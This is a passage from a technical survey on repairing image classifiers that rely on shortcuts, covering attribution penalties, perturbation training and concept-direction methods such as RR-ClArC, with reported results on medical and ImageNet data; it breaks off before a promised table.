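An input gradient describes the output only near the current input. For example, if the output is min(x, 1) and x = 2, the gradient is zero, although lowering x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients addresses this problem, called saturation, by averaging the gradient along the straight line from a reference input x′ to x and multiplying by the distance. In the example, with x′ = 0, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1. In general, the attributions add up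 to the difference between the outputs at x and x′.

The choice of reference is awkward. With an all-black reference image, the distance at every black pixel is zero, so black pixels can never receive any attribution. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, draw the references from the training data instead. Their expected-gradients attribution for feature i is

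E[ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ],

averaged over random references x′ and random positions α between 0 and 1 along the line. Integrated gradients normally needs 20 to 300 gradient evaluations for each input, too many to repeat at every training step. Erion and colleagues found that one random draw is enough during training, because the errors average out over many examples.

For a penalty on expected-gradients attributions to correct a shortcut, the references need to include inputs on which the shortcut has a different value. In the two-weight model, x₂ is 1 in every training input, so x₂ − x₂′ is always zero. The attribution to the shortcut is therefore zero even when w₂ is 3, and penalizing it would not correct the model. If half the inputs were (−1, −1) with a target of −4, the attribution to x₂ at (1, 1) would be 3, as it should be.

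Erion and colleagues mainly used attributions to impose general preferences, without masks, but one of their experiments has the form of a repair. They first trained a small network to predict leukaemia patients' drug responses from their gene activity. They then ran five extra epochs, alternating between the task loss and a term that makes related genes have similar attributions. Across ten retrainings, the corrected networks predicted drug response significantly better than networks without the term. The term gave no significant gain when they applied it to plain gradients, or when they shuffled the information about which genes are related.

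A similar penalty was less successful on a large pretrained model. When an ImageNet-trained VGG-16 was fine-tuned with a term that penalises differences between neighbouring pixels' attributions, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 70.9% to 69.9% after one epoch and to 67.4% after another quarter of an epoch.

Rieger and colleagues left expected gradients out of their skin-lesion comparison because they found it too slow and memory-intensive. Erion and colleagues dispute this. When they trained all of VGG-16 on the same images, expected gradients was faster than CDEP and used less memory, and CDEP could handle only four images at a time on their graphics card. They attribute CDEP's reported speed to the frozen layers, whose decompositions Rieger and colleagues had computed in advance. They also suspect that Rieger and colleagues drew more references than necessary. They accept, however, that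 CDEP will probably be more efficient when an engineer trains only part of the network and needs scores for only a few groups of pixels. Many repairs meet both conditions. CDEP also needs a decomposition rule for every type of layer, while expected gradients works on any network with gradients.

### The energy loss

The penalties above need to know which pixels are forbidden. If the annotation is a box around the object instead, a loss that asks for high attribution everywhere inside it will also reward attention to any background in the box. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, propose a loss based on the share of attribution that falls inside the box. If aᵢ⁺ is the attribution of pixel i, with negative values set to zero, and bᵢ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, the share is

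E = Σᵢ bᵢaᵢ⁺ / Σᵢ aᵢ⁺,

and the energy loss is −E. The model can concentrate its attribution on any part of the box. It also can't improve the score by shrinking the whole map, because that changes the numerator and the denominator by the same factor.

The energy loss ignores negative attributions, so it does not penalise a model for treating the background as evidence against a class. In the two-weight model, with x₁ inside the box, the initial contributions are 1 and 3, so E is 0.25. The repaired weights (4, 0) raise E to 1. The weights (5, −1) also give an E of 1 and fit the training data equally well, but they produce an output of 6 instead of 4 on the shifted input.

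Rao and colleagues compared this loss with three earlier ones on two datasets of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. All the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the extra loss was applied while they learned the new task, so these experiments test prevention rather than correction. The energy loss gave the best trade-off between E and classification performance. Among the earlier losses, an L1 loss, which favors maps that fill the box evenly, gave the best overlap between the box and the highlighted area.

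The choice of network mattered as much as the choice of loss. B-cos networks did best for pixel-level attributions. Each output of a B-cos network is a weighted sum of the input pixels, with weights that depend on the image, and the terms of that sum serve as the attribution map. On VOC, a B-cos network reached an E of 71.7% with an F1 of 79.4%, while the highest E for a standard ResNet-50 was 55.8%, with an F1 of 69.0%. Computing the attributions at an intermediate layer during training improved the pixel-level maps by a similar amount and made training up to about twice as fast.

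The loss needed few annotations. With boxes on 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs), E rose by up to 23 percentage points and F1 fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. Rao and colleagues also enlarged the boxes by up to 50% to imitate careless annotation. This had almost no effect on networks trained with the energy loss but markedly worsened results with the L1 loss, because the L1 loss also encourages attribution in the added background.

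A larger share of attribution inside the box does not necessarily improve classification. On ordinary test photographs, Rao and colleagues mostly saw accuracy fall as E rose, because the background there is still informative. Waterbirds is the more relevant test, since every training bird in their version had its usual background. With boxes on 1% of the training images, the energy loss raised a B-cos network's accuracy for waterbirds on land from 43.4% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% for the L1 loss. The energy loss also raised overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%. These gains required very little annotation, but 56% is only slightly better than guessing between two classes.

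### When the gradient is small but the model still uses the shortcut

A gradient penalty can be nearly zero on the training data while the model still uses the shortcut. Suppose part of a model's output is tanh(5x₂), where x₂ is 1 for images with a patch and −1 for images without one. The slope at both values is about 0.0009, so the squared gradient is negligible on every training image. Yet adding a patch changes this part of the output from almost −1 to almost 1. The slope is steep only between the two values, where there are no training images. Many real shortcuts are like this because they depend on a feature that is either present or absent, such as a patch. Integrated gradients computed along the line from one value to the other would detect this shortcut, because the line crosses the steep part.

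*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows the same failure in a small trained network. Its inputs had two coordinates, and the network was supposed to ignore the vertical one. With the gradient penalty, the decision boundary was vertical close to each training point, as it should be, but curved between the points. Strong weight decay, an ordinary penalty on large weights, straightened the boundary.

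They also prove a version of this for Gaussian process regression, where the smoothness of the fitted function is an explicit setting. Even if the slope along the shortcut is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut by δ can still change the output by at least an amount that grows with δ. That amount is small only if the function is very smooth. Smoothness is an imprecise remedy for a neural network because an engineer usually cannot impose it on the shortcut alone, and a model that is too smooth also responds less to the true feature.

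### Training on perturbed inputs

Heo and colleagues therefore change the forbidden pixels during training and require the prediction to stay correct. With m marking the forbidden pixels and ℓ the task loss, they minimise

ℓ(f(x), y) + α · max ℓ(f(x + ε·m), y),

where the maximum is over all changes ε of at most κ per pixel. They approximate it in three ways. One averages the loss over random noise. Another, projected gradient descent (PGD), searches for the most harmful change by repeatedly moving the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. The third, interval bound propagation, passes the whole range of allowed pixel values through the network and calculates a guaranteed limit on the damage.

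The size of κ determines what this training can detect. In the tanh example, a change of 0.5 moves x₂ from 1 to 0.5, where the function is still 0.99, so training would not detect the shortcut. A change of 2 moves x₂ to its other value and reveals the shortcut's full effect.

Adding random noise to forbidden inputs also works less well when there are many of them. Heo and colleagues consider a linear regression with D irrelevant inputs, each an exact copy of the target, and one relevant input that equals the target plus noise of variance 1/K. When the model is trained with random noise on the irrelevant inputs, the relevant input gets the weight K/(K + D). With K = 10, that is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant inputs and 0.01 for 990, because the noise averages out when the model spreads its weight over many copies. Heo and colleagues suggest combining perturbations with a gradient penalty, which acts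 on every forbidden pixel directly.

Their experiments used small networks for digits, plant leaves and skin lesions. Only the test on Salient ImageNet started from a pretrained model, a ResNet-18. Salient ImageNet is a set of photographs with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions. For the first three datasets, the table gives accuracy on the worst class or group. For Salient ImageNet, it gives average accuracy and, after the slash, relative core sensitivity, which is higher when the model depends less on the irrelevant region. All figures are percentages.

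| Training | Digits with decoys | Plant leaves | Skin lesions | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 96.4 / 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 88.3 / 52.5 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | not tested |
| PGD perturbations | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 93.8 / 58.7 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | not tested |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 94.6 / 65.0 |

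In the digit images, a decoy that gives away the label fills half the picture and changes sides at random. Neither the gradient penalty nor the perturbations came close to solving this task alone, but the combination did. To find out why, Heo and colleagues examined the gradients of two of their networks. In the network with the gradient penalty, the typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023, which was 26% of the gradient on the digit. In the network trained with interval bounds, the gradient on the decoy was 6.7, or 5% of the gradient on the digit. The gradient penalty had made the first network less sensitive to everything, so it would get a far better absolute score than the second, despite its worse relative score.

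In the skin-lesion results, the corrections also reduced accuracy on cancers. Ordinary training correctly classified 55.9% of benign lesions without a patch and 79.6% of cancers. CDEP raised accuracy on these benign lesions to 72.1% but lowered it on cancers to 62.2%, and the gradient penalty had a similar effect. PGD with a gradient penalty reached 69.6% on the benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers, which is still a serious drop of nine points from ordinary training for a cancer test. Heo and colleagues think CDEP may have done worse in their experiments than in those of Rieger and colleagues because they trained a different network and measured different things.

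On the one pretrained model, the gradient penalty lowered accuracy by eight points and reduced dependence on the irrelevant region only modestly. With perturbations added, accuracy fell by less than two points and dependence fell much more. This is encouraging for repairs, but the test covered only six classes and about 600 images, and the extra loss was again applied during ordinary fine-tuning. Interval bounds are also unlikely to help with large pretrained models, since Heo and colleagues recommend them only for networks with fewer than four layers. PGD has no such limit, but each step of its search needs another pass through the network.

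Two of the same researchers later returned to attributions with a simpler objective. In *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025) argue that ordinary attributions are too unreliable to train on, and they optimise simultaneously for robust explanations and less reliance on the shortcut. Requiring an attribution to stay small when the input changes makes it harder for the model to meet the objective with a function that is flat only at the training points. They report 20% fewer misclassified test examples than the best earlier methods, or about 80 errors where an earlier method made 100.

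## Penalties on concept directions inside the network

A mask cannot isolate a fault that covers the whole image, such as a change in brightness, but the fault may be easier to isolate inside the network. If brightening an image always shifts a layer's activations in roughly the same direction, an engineer can penalise the model for responding to that direction without penalising its response to others.

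In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) built such a penalty and used it to repair trained networks. They split each network at its last convolutional layer. The layers up to that point turn an image x into activations a(x), and the head turns a(x) into the output. A convolutional layer produces a grid of numbers for each channel, with one number per image region. To estimate a direction, they keep only the largest number in each grid, so a(x) has one entry per channel and does not record where in the image something appeared.

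### Estimating the direction

To find a concept direction, an engineer usually starts with images that a person has labelled t = 1 if they contain the artefact and t = 0 if they do not. The engineer trains a linear classifier on the network's activations for these images to separate the two groups, then uses the classifier's weight vector as the concept direction. Most researchers use a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the widest gap between two groups, but logistic, ridge and lasso regression also work.

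Dreyer and colleagues prefer the "signal" method, which multiplies deviations from the average:

h = Σ (a(x) − ā)(t − t̄),

where ā is the mean activation and t̄ the mean label. Each entry of h is proportional to the covariance between one channel and the label. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, prove that with yes-or-no labels this vector points from the mean activation of the images without the artefact to the mean activation of the images with it.

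The two methods can give very different directions. Take a layer with two channels, where the artefact raises the first channel by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. An unrelated feature, say hair on the skin, raises or lowers both channels together, with a variance of 0.5 in each. Each channel also has independent noise with a variance of 0.1. Hair is equally common in both groups of images, so it cancels out of the difference between the means, and the signal direction is (1, 0). A classifier can do better by subtracting part of the second channel, which removes some of the hair's effect. The score a₁ − k·a₂ has a noise variance of

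0.5(1 − k)² + 0.1(1 + k²),

which is smallest at k = 0.83. The classifier's direction is therefore about (1, −0.83), 40 degrees from the true one. This is a good direction for deciding whether an image contains the artefact. For correcting the model it is a poor one, because it also changes the head's response to a channel that the artefact does not affect.

The scale of the activations causes a similar problem. If a channel's values become ten times larger, so do the artefact's effect on that channel and the channel's entry in the signal direction. But in a logistic regression without a penalty on large weights, the channel's weight becomes ten times smaller. Rescaling the channels beforehand helps, but Pahde and colleagues note that engineers often skip this step.

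To measure how close an estimated direction is to the true one, Dreyer and colleagues added the artefact to clean images and recorded how the activations changed. They computed the cosine similarity between the average change and the estimated direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In a VGG-16 network, the signal directions scored above 0.9 and the classifier directions below 0.6. Scores for individual images were lower, partly because some artefacts barely alter some images, such as a black timestamp on a dark background. In *Navigating Neural Space*, the signal direction was closer to the true one at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, although the classifiers were better at separating images with and without the artefact.

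Heat maps would not have revealed this difference. When Dreyer and colleagues traced each direction back to the pixels, the signal and SVM directions highlighted the planted timestamp about equally well.

A skewed direction can also mislead an engineer during diagnosis. A TCAV score is the share of images for which moving the activations along the direction raises the class score, so 0.5 means no consistent effect. Pahde and colleagues tested TCAV on synthetic birds in which a single part, such as the beak or the wing, determined the class, so any accurate network had to use that part. The score showed complete dependence in all three networks when computed with signal directions, but understated the dependence in two of them when computed with classifier directions.

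### Adding or removing the artefact's direction

Two earlier corrections belong to a framework called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Both change the activations themselves:

a′(x) = a(x) + γ(x)·h.

Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) does this during fine-tuning. It sets γ(x) so that every image's activation along h equals the average for images with the artefact, and leaves the labels unchanged. Every image then appears to contain the artefact, so the artefact no longer helps predict the label.

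However, the head can fit such data while still responding to the artefact. Suppose its output includes a term u·s + c, where s is 1 with the artefact and 0 without it, and c is a constant. The term should always be zero, but the flawed network has u = 3 and c = 0. During fine-tuning s is 1 for every image, so the error disappears once u + c = 0. Gradient descent changes u and c by equal amounts and stops at u = 1.5 and c = −1.5. The head is now right on images with the artefact but wrong on images without it, and its sensitivity to the artefact has only halved. Dreyer and colleagues likewise object that A-ClArC acts on the model's sensitivity only indirectly and may leave part of the shortcut in place.

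Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) needs no training and leaves the weights unchanged. It intervenes when the finished model is running. With v as the concept direction scaled to length 1, and z as the mean activation of images without the artefact, it replaces each activation vector a by

a − v · (v · (a − z)).

Every image then has the same activation along v. According to *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024), this requires that the artefact raise activations along v and that every other concept lie at right angles to v, so that clean images do not differ along it. Real networks rarely meet the second condition.

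Both methods also act before the head has computed any class score, so neither can correct one class and spare the others.

### Penalising the head's response

Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), the method that Dreyer and colleagues introduced, leaves the activations alone and adds a term to the loss during fine-tuning:

L_RR(x) = (∇ₐf(a(x)) · h)²,

where f is the head. The product in brackets is how fast the output changes when the activations move along the artefact's direction. This is the input-gradient penalty moved to a hidden layer, with a direction in place of a mask. In the example with u and c, the term equals u², so training reduces u itself and a change in the constant is no help.

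With several classes, the penalty applies to a weighted sum of the head's outputs, Σ mₖfₖ. If every weight mₖ is 1, an artefact that raises one class score by 2 and lowers another by 2 leaves the sum unchanged, so the penalty is zero. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each class a random sign, +1 or −1, for each image. Averaged over the signs, the square of the summed effects equals the sum of their squares, here 2² + 2² = 8, so opposite effects no longer cancel. This improved the correction slightly in their tests. To correct a single class, the engineer gives it a weight of 1 and all others 0.

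All layers up to and including the chosen one stay frozen, because the vector h describes how those layers respond to the artefact. If their weights changed during fine-tuning, the artefact could shift the activations in a new direction while the penalty still acted on the old one.

The penalty needs a gradient only with respect to the chosen layer, so the extra backward pass can stop there instead of continuing to the pixels. On VGG-16, RR-ClArC lengthened training by about 20% on average over four datasets, compared with 73% for the input-gradient penalty. The difference was far greater for EfficientNet-B0, a network designed to use fewer parameters. Training it for one epoch on skin lesions took 105 seconds with ordinary fine-tuning, 108 with RR-ClArC and 1,383 with the input-gradient penalty.

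### Results on four datasets

To test repair, Dreyer and colleagues trained ImageNet-pretrained VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 networks on data with a shortcut, then corrected them with 10 more epochs of fine-tuning. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a copy for 10 epochs without the correction.

They planted three of the four shortcuts. In the bone-age X-rays, they brightened 20% of the images in one age group. In the skin-lesion photographs, they hid a text message in the lowest-order bits of the pixel values of some melanoma images, a change people can hardly see. On ImageNet, they printed a timestamp on half the pictures of tench, a fish. To make the networks rely more on the timestamp, they also stamped 0.1% of images from all classes and labelled them as tench. The fourth shortcut was already in CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair. Many portraits show dark-haired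 men in suits, and the networks had learned to treat a collar as evidence against blond hair.

The table gives the accuracy of the VGG-16 networks in per cent, first on clean test images and then on the shifted test set, where every image contains the artefact. For CelebA, the shifted set consists of the original test portraits that show a collar.

| Correction | Bone age, brightness | Skin lesions, hidden message | ImageNet, timestamp | Hair colour, collar |
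|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.2 / 34.9 | 68.7 / 43.5 | 93.7 / 82.8 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 78.8 / 49.8 | 76.7 / 42.8 | 68.6 / 49.6 | 93.7 / 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 78.9 / 77.4 | 75.1 / 49.0 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 56.6 / 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 77.8 / 69.0 | 75.2 / 49.5 | 67.7 / 60.9 | 93.0 / 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 78.8 / 77.7 | 74.3 / 57.0 | 68.5 / 62.6 | 93.6 / 92.6 |

RR-ClArC had the highest accuracy on the shifted test set in all 12 combinations of network and dataset, tying with P-ClArC in one. On the skin lesions, it raised VGG-16's accuracy on the shifted test set from 34.9% to 57.0% and lowered its clean accuracy from 76.2% to 74.3%. The average size of the head's response along the concept direction fell by 97%, compared with 42% for A-ClArC. The corrected network was still 17 points less accurate on images with the message than on images without it, so removing most of the response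 to one direction evidently did not remove the message's whole effect.

Penalties on concept directions show their clearest advantage over pixel penalties on the brightness shift. The mask had to cover the entire X-ray, and the input-gradient penalty left VGG-16 at 49.8% on the brightened images. Tuning on the validation data gave an explanation weight λ of only 0.05 for that network, compared with 500,000 for the collars, probably because a stronger penalty would have suppressed the evidence along with the brightness. The input-gradient penalty gained 1.6 and 5.3 points on the other two networks, while RR-ClArC gained 26 to 28 points on all three.

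For collars, which occupy specific pixels, the two penalties performed about equally well. In ResNet-18, accuracy on portraits with collars rose from 58.3% to 74.7% with the input-gradient penalty and 75.3% with RR-ClArC. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 58.3% to 75.6% and 77.6%, respectively. The standard errors are close to three points, so these results do not show that either penalty is better.

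On EfficientNet-B0, RR-ClArC reduced the head's response along the collar direction to almost zero, but the share of pixel attribution on the collar fell only from 26.1% to 21.3%. The input-gradient penalty lowered it to 14.3%. Information about the collar may have reached the output along other directions in the same layer.

Dreyer and colleagues say that RR-ClArC did not significantly hurt accuracy on clean images. That is fair for VGG-16 but understates the drop for some other networks. On clean images, ResNet-18 fell from 75.1% to 71.1% on bone age, and EfficientNet-B0 fell from 84.2% to 78.7% on skin lesions and from 96.6% to 92.0% on hair colour. P-ClArC sometimes failed badly, reducing VGG-16 to 56.6% on clean portraits and EfficientNet-B0 to 19.7% on clean skin lesions.

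In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues again applied RR-ClArC to networks that had already learned a shortcut, but with different estimates of the direction. On skin-lesion images with a visible timestamp, correcting VGG-16 with the signal direction lowered the timestamp's share of attribution from 62% to 26%, while the SVM direction lowered it only to 55%. In ResNet-18, the signal direction raised accuracy on images with the timestamp from 54% to 73%, and the SVM direction raised it to 59%. However, the signal direction also reduced clean accuracy more, from 84% to 76%.

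The advantage was smaller for band-aids, an artefact that the dataset already contained. The signal direction again lowered the attribution share most in VGG-16, from 51% to 31%. But ResNet-18 stayed at 79% on images with a pasted band-aid with every direction, and EfficientNet-B0 fell only from 82% to 79% with the signal direction. Pahde and colleagues point out that band-aids had little effect on these two networks before correction, so there was little to correct, and that their automatic cut-outs of band-aids contain errors. The same group in Berlin developed the signal directions, RR-ClArC and most of these tests, so an independent replication would be especially valuable.

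### Correcting one class and sparing others

Although a timestamp is misleading evidence for a tench, digits are good evidence for a digital clock. To find classes for which such features are legitimate evidence, Dreyer and colleagues added timestamps to ImageNet pictures and selected the 20 classes whose scores rose most. For VGG-16, these included web sites, scoreboards, digital clocks and cash machines.

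A-ClArC and P-ClArC both made VGG-16 noticeably less accurate on clean pictures of these classes. RR-ClArC did the same when it penalised every class, but not when it penalised only the tench score. The input-gradient penalty, also restricted to tench, did not noticeably reduce accuracy on these pictures either.

P-ClArC had the opposite effect in ResNet-18, increasing accuracy on the 20 classes. It moves every image to the same level along the direction, so it adds the timestamp feature to images that have less of it than average. This can help a class that relies on similar features, but it is undesirable in a method meant to remove an artefact.

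Choosing which classes to penalise requires judgement about the task. If the engineer applies the penalty only to the tench class, and the network also uses timestamps as a shortcut for a class that nobody has checked, the network will keep using that shortcut.

### What a misaligned direction does

Suppose the head responds to two features. The first coordinate of the activations carries the task feature and the second carries the bias, so the true bias direction is (0, 1). The head's gradient is (0.8, 0.6). The engineer's estimate of the bias direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one.

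The head's response along the estimate is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Projecting the estimate out of the gradient leaves

(0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 · (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168).

The correct direction would have left (0.8, 0). The misaligned direction removes 72% of the sensitivity to the task feature. It also leaves some of the bias with its sign reversed, so the artefact now lowers the output instead of raising it. The repair still looks perfect by the engineer's measure, because the response along the estimated direction is exactly zero.

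Fine-tuning can make the leftover bias worse. The task loss pushes the head to respond to the task feature again, while a strong penalty keeps its gradient at right angles to the estimate. If the task sensitivity returns to 0.8 under that constraint, the gradient becomes (0.8, −0.6). The head is then as sensitive to the bias as it was before the repair, but in the opposite direction.

A similarity of 0.8 is well above what the classifier directions achieved in VGG-16, but the example exaggerates the danger. Because it has only two coordinates, any error in the estimate must fall on the task feature. A real layer has hundreds of channels, so part of the error will fall on features that the head hardly uses. Still, Dreyer and colleagues found that raising λ improved accuracy on the shifted test set up to a point and then reduced it. They expect this damage when the estimate is imperfect or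 when the artefact shares a direction with useful features.

### Accurate probes that detect something else

An engineer who cannot insert the artefact into clean images has no true direction to compare with. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) shows that the accuracy of a classifier, or probe, in recognising a concept in new images is a poor test of its concept direction, though researchers often rely on it.

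They used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, without further training, and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings. For each object they trained a probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing the object. For cars, these might be empty streets. They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary negatives, so none of its training images contained the object.

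On average, the second probe still recognised the object with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the normal probe and 50% for guessing. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear together. Much of what a normal probe detects is therefore the object's usual setting. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the test images' backgrounds with random ones, the accuracy of normal probes dropped from 83% to 55%.

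The signal method does not solve this problem. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 54% in the same test, and more training images did not help. The method averages out noise that is unrelated to the label, but any feature that is more common in one group than in the other enters the direction in proportion to the difference. Suppose 80% of the images with band-aids show pale skin, compared with 30% of those without. If the two features add up in the activations, the estimated direction is the band-aid's direction plus half the direction for pale skin. Penalizing this estimated direction would also discourage the network from using skin tone, which may matter to the diagnosis.

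The signal direction did better on planted artefacts than on band-aids, probably in part because planted artefacts don't occur together with other features. When researchers add a timestamp to randomly chosen images of one class, the difference between the means isolates the timestamp. Artefacts that arise in a clinic come with particular patients, cameras and lesions, so the difference between the means can also reflect those features.

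Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did not test any corrections, but they suggest that signal directions may be particularly useful for removing bias because these directions capture everything correlated with the concept. That would be an advantage only if all the correlated features were harmful. They got more specific directions by training probes to match the object's outline, and these probes kept 59% accuracy on random backgrounds. However, the outlines require the annotation work that concept directions were supposed to avoid.

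Another remedy is to collect better examples. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use a first estimate of the direction to find more examples. They score each image by the product h · a(x) and show the highest-scoring images to a person, who corrects the labels. They then recompute the direction from the corrected labels and repeat. This lets an annotator start from a handful of examples without going through the whole dataset. When the annotator rejects a high-scoring image of pale skin without a band-aid, that image also gives a classifier the kind of counterexample it needs. The signal method benefits less because it relies on averages, which one counterexample barely changes.

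Pahde and colleagues applied this procedure to skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, and report finding and reducing shortcuts in all four. They tested vision transformers as well as convolutional networks. They also warn that a network may represent the colour patterns of a dangerous lesion and natural variation in skin tone along overlapping directions. More careful labelling may improve the estimate of a direction, but it can't separate two features that the frozen layers have merged.

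### Correcting only when the artefact is present

Bareeva and colleagues examined how much such overlap matters for P-ClArC. In their skin lesion test, the artefact was a bright reflection. Clean images varied considerably along its direction, and those with pale skin or white patches scored high. In a second test, on synthetic birds, they added a green box to a third of the training images of one class and relabelled those images as the other class. In ResNet-18, clean images of the second class then also activated the green-box direction. Removing that direction made the network misclassify many of them, and accuracy on clean images fell from 98.8% to 40.1%.

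Their remedy is to run the model normally first and apply P-ClArC only if a condition holds. The condition can be that the model predicts a class associated with the artefact, that a separate classifier detects the artefact in the image, or both. With the artefact detector, ResNet-18's accuracy recovered to 97.6% on clean birds and rose from 12.1% to 97.0% on birds with the green box.

The results on skin lesions were more mixed. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then on images to which Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection.

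| Correction | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 / 50.1 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| P-ClArC on every image | 61.0 / 45.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
| Only for associated classes | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Only if both conditions hold | 83.0 / 50.3 | 79.2 / 27.4 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

The conditions recovered most of the lost accuracy on clean images, largely because P-ClArC was no longer applied to them. But they also left some faulty predictions uncorrected. With both conditions, VGG-16 classified only 27.4% of the images with reflections correctly, compared with 56.8% when P-ClArC was applied to every image. Bareeva and colleagues attribute this to conditions that fail to trigger when they should. Using only the predicted class as a condition gave VGG-16 a better balance between accuracy on clean images and on images with reflections,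 but it requires the engineer to know which classes the artefact biases the model towards.

Applying P-ClArC conditionally also doesn't help a patient whose photograph contains a reflection, because it still removes the whole direction from that image, including any part that describes the lesion.

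## Choosing which weights to change

A penalty on a concept direction requires the engineer to freeze the layers below it. Most other penalties allow the engineer to train every weight at a small learning rate, train only the layers above a chosen point, train only the final layer, or freeze the whole network and add new layers to it.

The choice matters because upper layers can only work with what the lower layers pass on. Suppose the frozen layers pass on a single number, a + s, where a is the true feature and s the shortcut. The final layer multiplies this number by a weight, so the output is always equally sensitive to both, and removing the shortcut removes the true feature too. Now suppose the frozen layers pass on two numbers, a + s and a + 2s. Final-layer weights of 2 and −1 give

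2(a + s) − (a + 2s) = a,

which removes the shortcut even though both numbers contain it. A final layer can therefore reweight features that are already present, but it cannot create a missing one.

| What the engineer trains | What this can correct | What it cannot correct | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, at a small learning rate | How the network forms its features, for every class | Faults that need larger changes than the learning rate allows | Damage to features that other classes or tasks need |
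| Layers above a chosen point | How the network combines the frozen features | Features that the frozen layers have merged or lost | The shortcut still reaches the output through other features |
| The final layer alone | How much each feature counts for each class | Anything that needs a new combination of features | Loss of evidence that shares features with the shortcut |
| An added concept layer | How much each named concept counts for each class | Concepts missing from the list | Lower accuracy, and concept scores that measure something else |
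| Added low-rank matrices | Features inside the network | Faults that need a more complex change than the matrices can express | Overfitting if the matrices are too large |

### All weights at a small learning rate

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf (2022), in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned all the weights of vision transformers already trained to classify ImageNet, so their experiment tests the repair of existing models. They wanted the models to rely less on backgrounds in general, rather than to correct one known shortcut. In one example, snow had led a model to classify a bus as a snowplough.

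Their attribution method, which produces what they call a relevance map, uses the transformer's attention. In each layer, several attention heads each compute a matrix A that records how much every image patch draws on every other patch. The method multiplies each entry of A by the gradient of the class score with respect to that entry, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads. The result, Ā, updates a running map R, which starts as the identity matrix:

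R ← R + Ā · R.

The transformer makes its prediction from one extra token, so that token's row in the final R gives the relevance of each patch.

Three loss terms act on each training image. The background loss is the mean squared relevance outside the object, with a target of 0. The foreground loss is the mean squared distance from 1 inside it. The confidence loss is the cross-entropy between the model's output and the class it currently predicts. The full objective is

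0.8 · (2 · L_background + 0.3 · L_foreground) + 0.2 · L_confidence.

After multiplication, the weights are 1.6, 0.24 and 0.2. Chefer and colleagues gave the foreground term a small weight because models more often overused the background than neglected parts of the object. They also did not want to force the model to use all parts of the object equally, since some are more informative than others.

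Training used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes, and ran for 50 epochs on a single graphics card. The masks came either from people or from TokenCut, which locates objects with a transformer trained without labels. The table shows the change in top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's top prediction is correct) in percentage points, averaged over seven models.

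| Test set | Masks from people | Masks from TokenCut |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-v2, a new sample of similar images | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet-A, photographs chosen because classifiers fail on them | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet, objects with varied backgrounds and viewpoints | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R, art and other renditions | +2.7 | +2.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

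The gains were smallest on sketches and art, which often have a plain background or none. This supports the explanation that the models had come to rely less on backgrounds. The automatic masks worked as well as the human ones, and the confidence loss needs no labels, so the method could in principle run on unlabelled images. Accuracy on the hardest images was still low, with the base-sized ViT-B rising from 16.0% to 24.1% on ImageNet-A.

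For comparison, Chefer and colleagues fine-tuned some of the same models with the input-gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. On ViT-B, this raised ImageNet-A accuracy to only 18.9%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose slightly instead of falling. The comparison may understate what the older penalty can do, because Chefer and colleagues found it hard to tune and had to search for new settings for each model.

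### Preserving what the model already does

The background and foreground terms constrain where the evidence lies, not which class it supports, so a model that mistakes a fox for a wolf because of its fur can satisfy both. Without a third term, the objective does not penalize a change that improves the map but makes the prediction wrong. Chefer and colleagues write that accuracy "plummets" without the third term, but their results are milder. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent on ImageNet, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet for two base-sized models.

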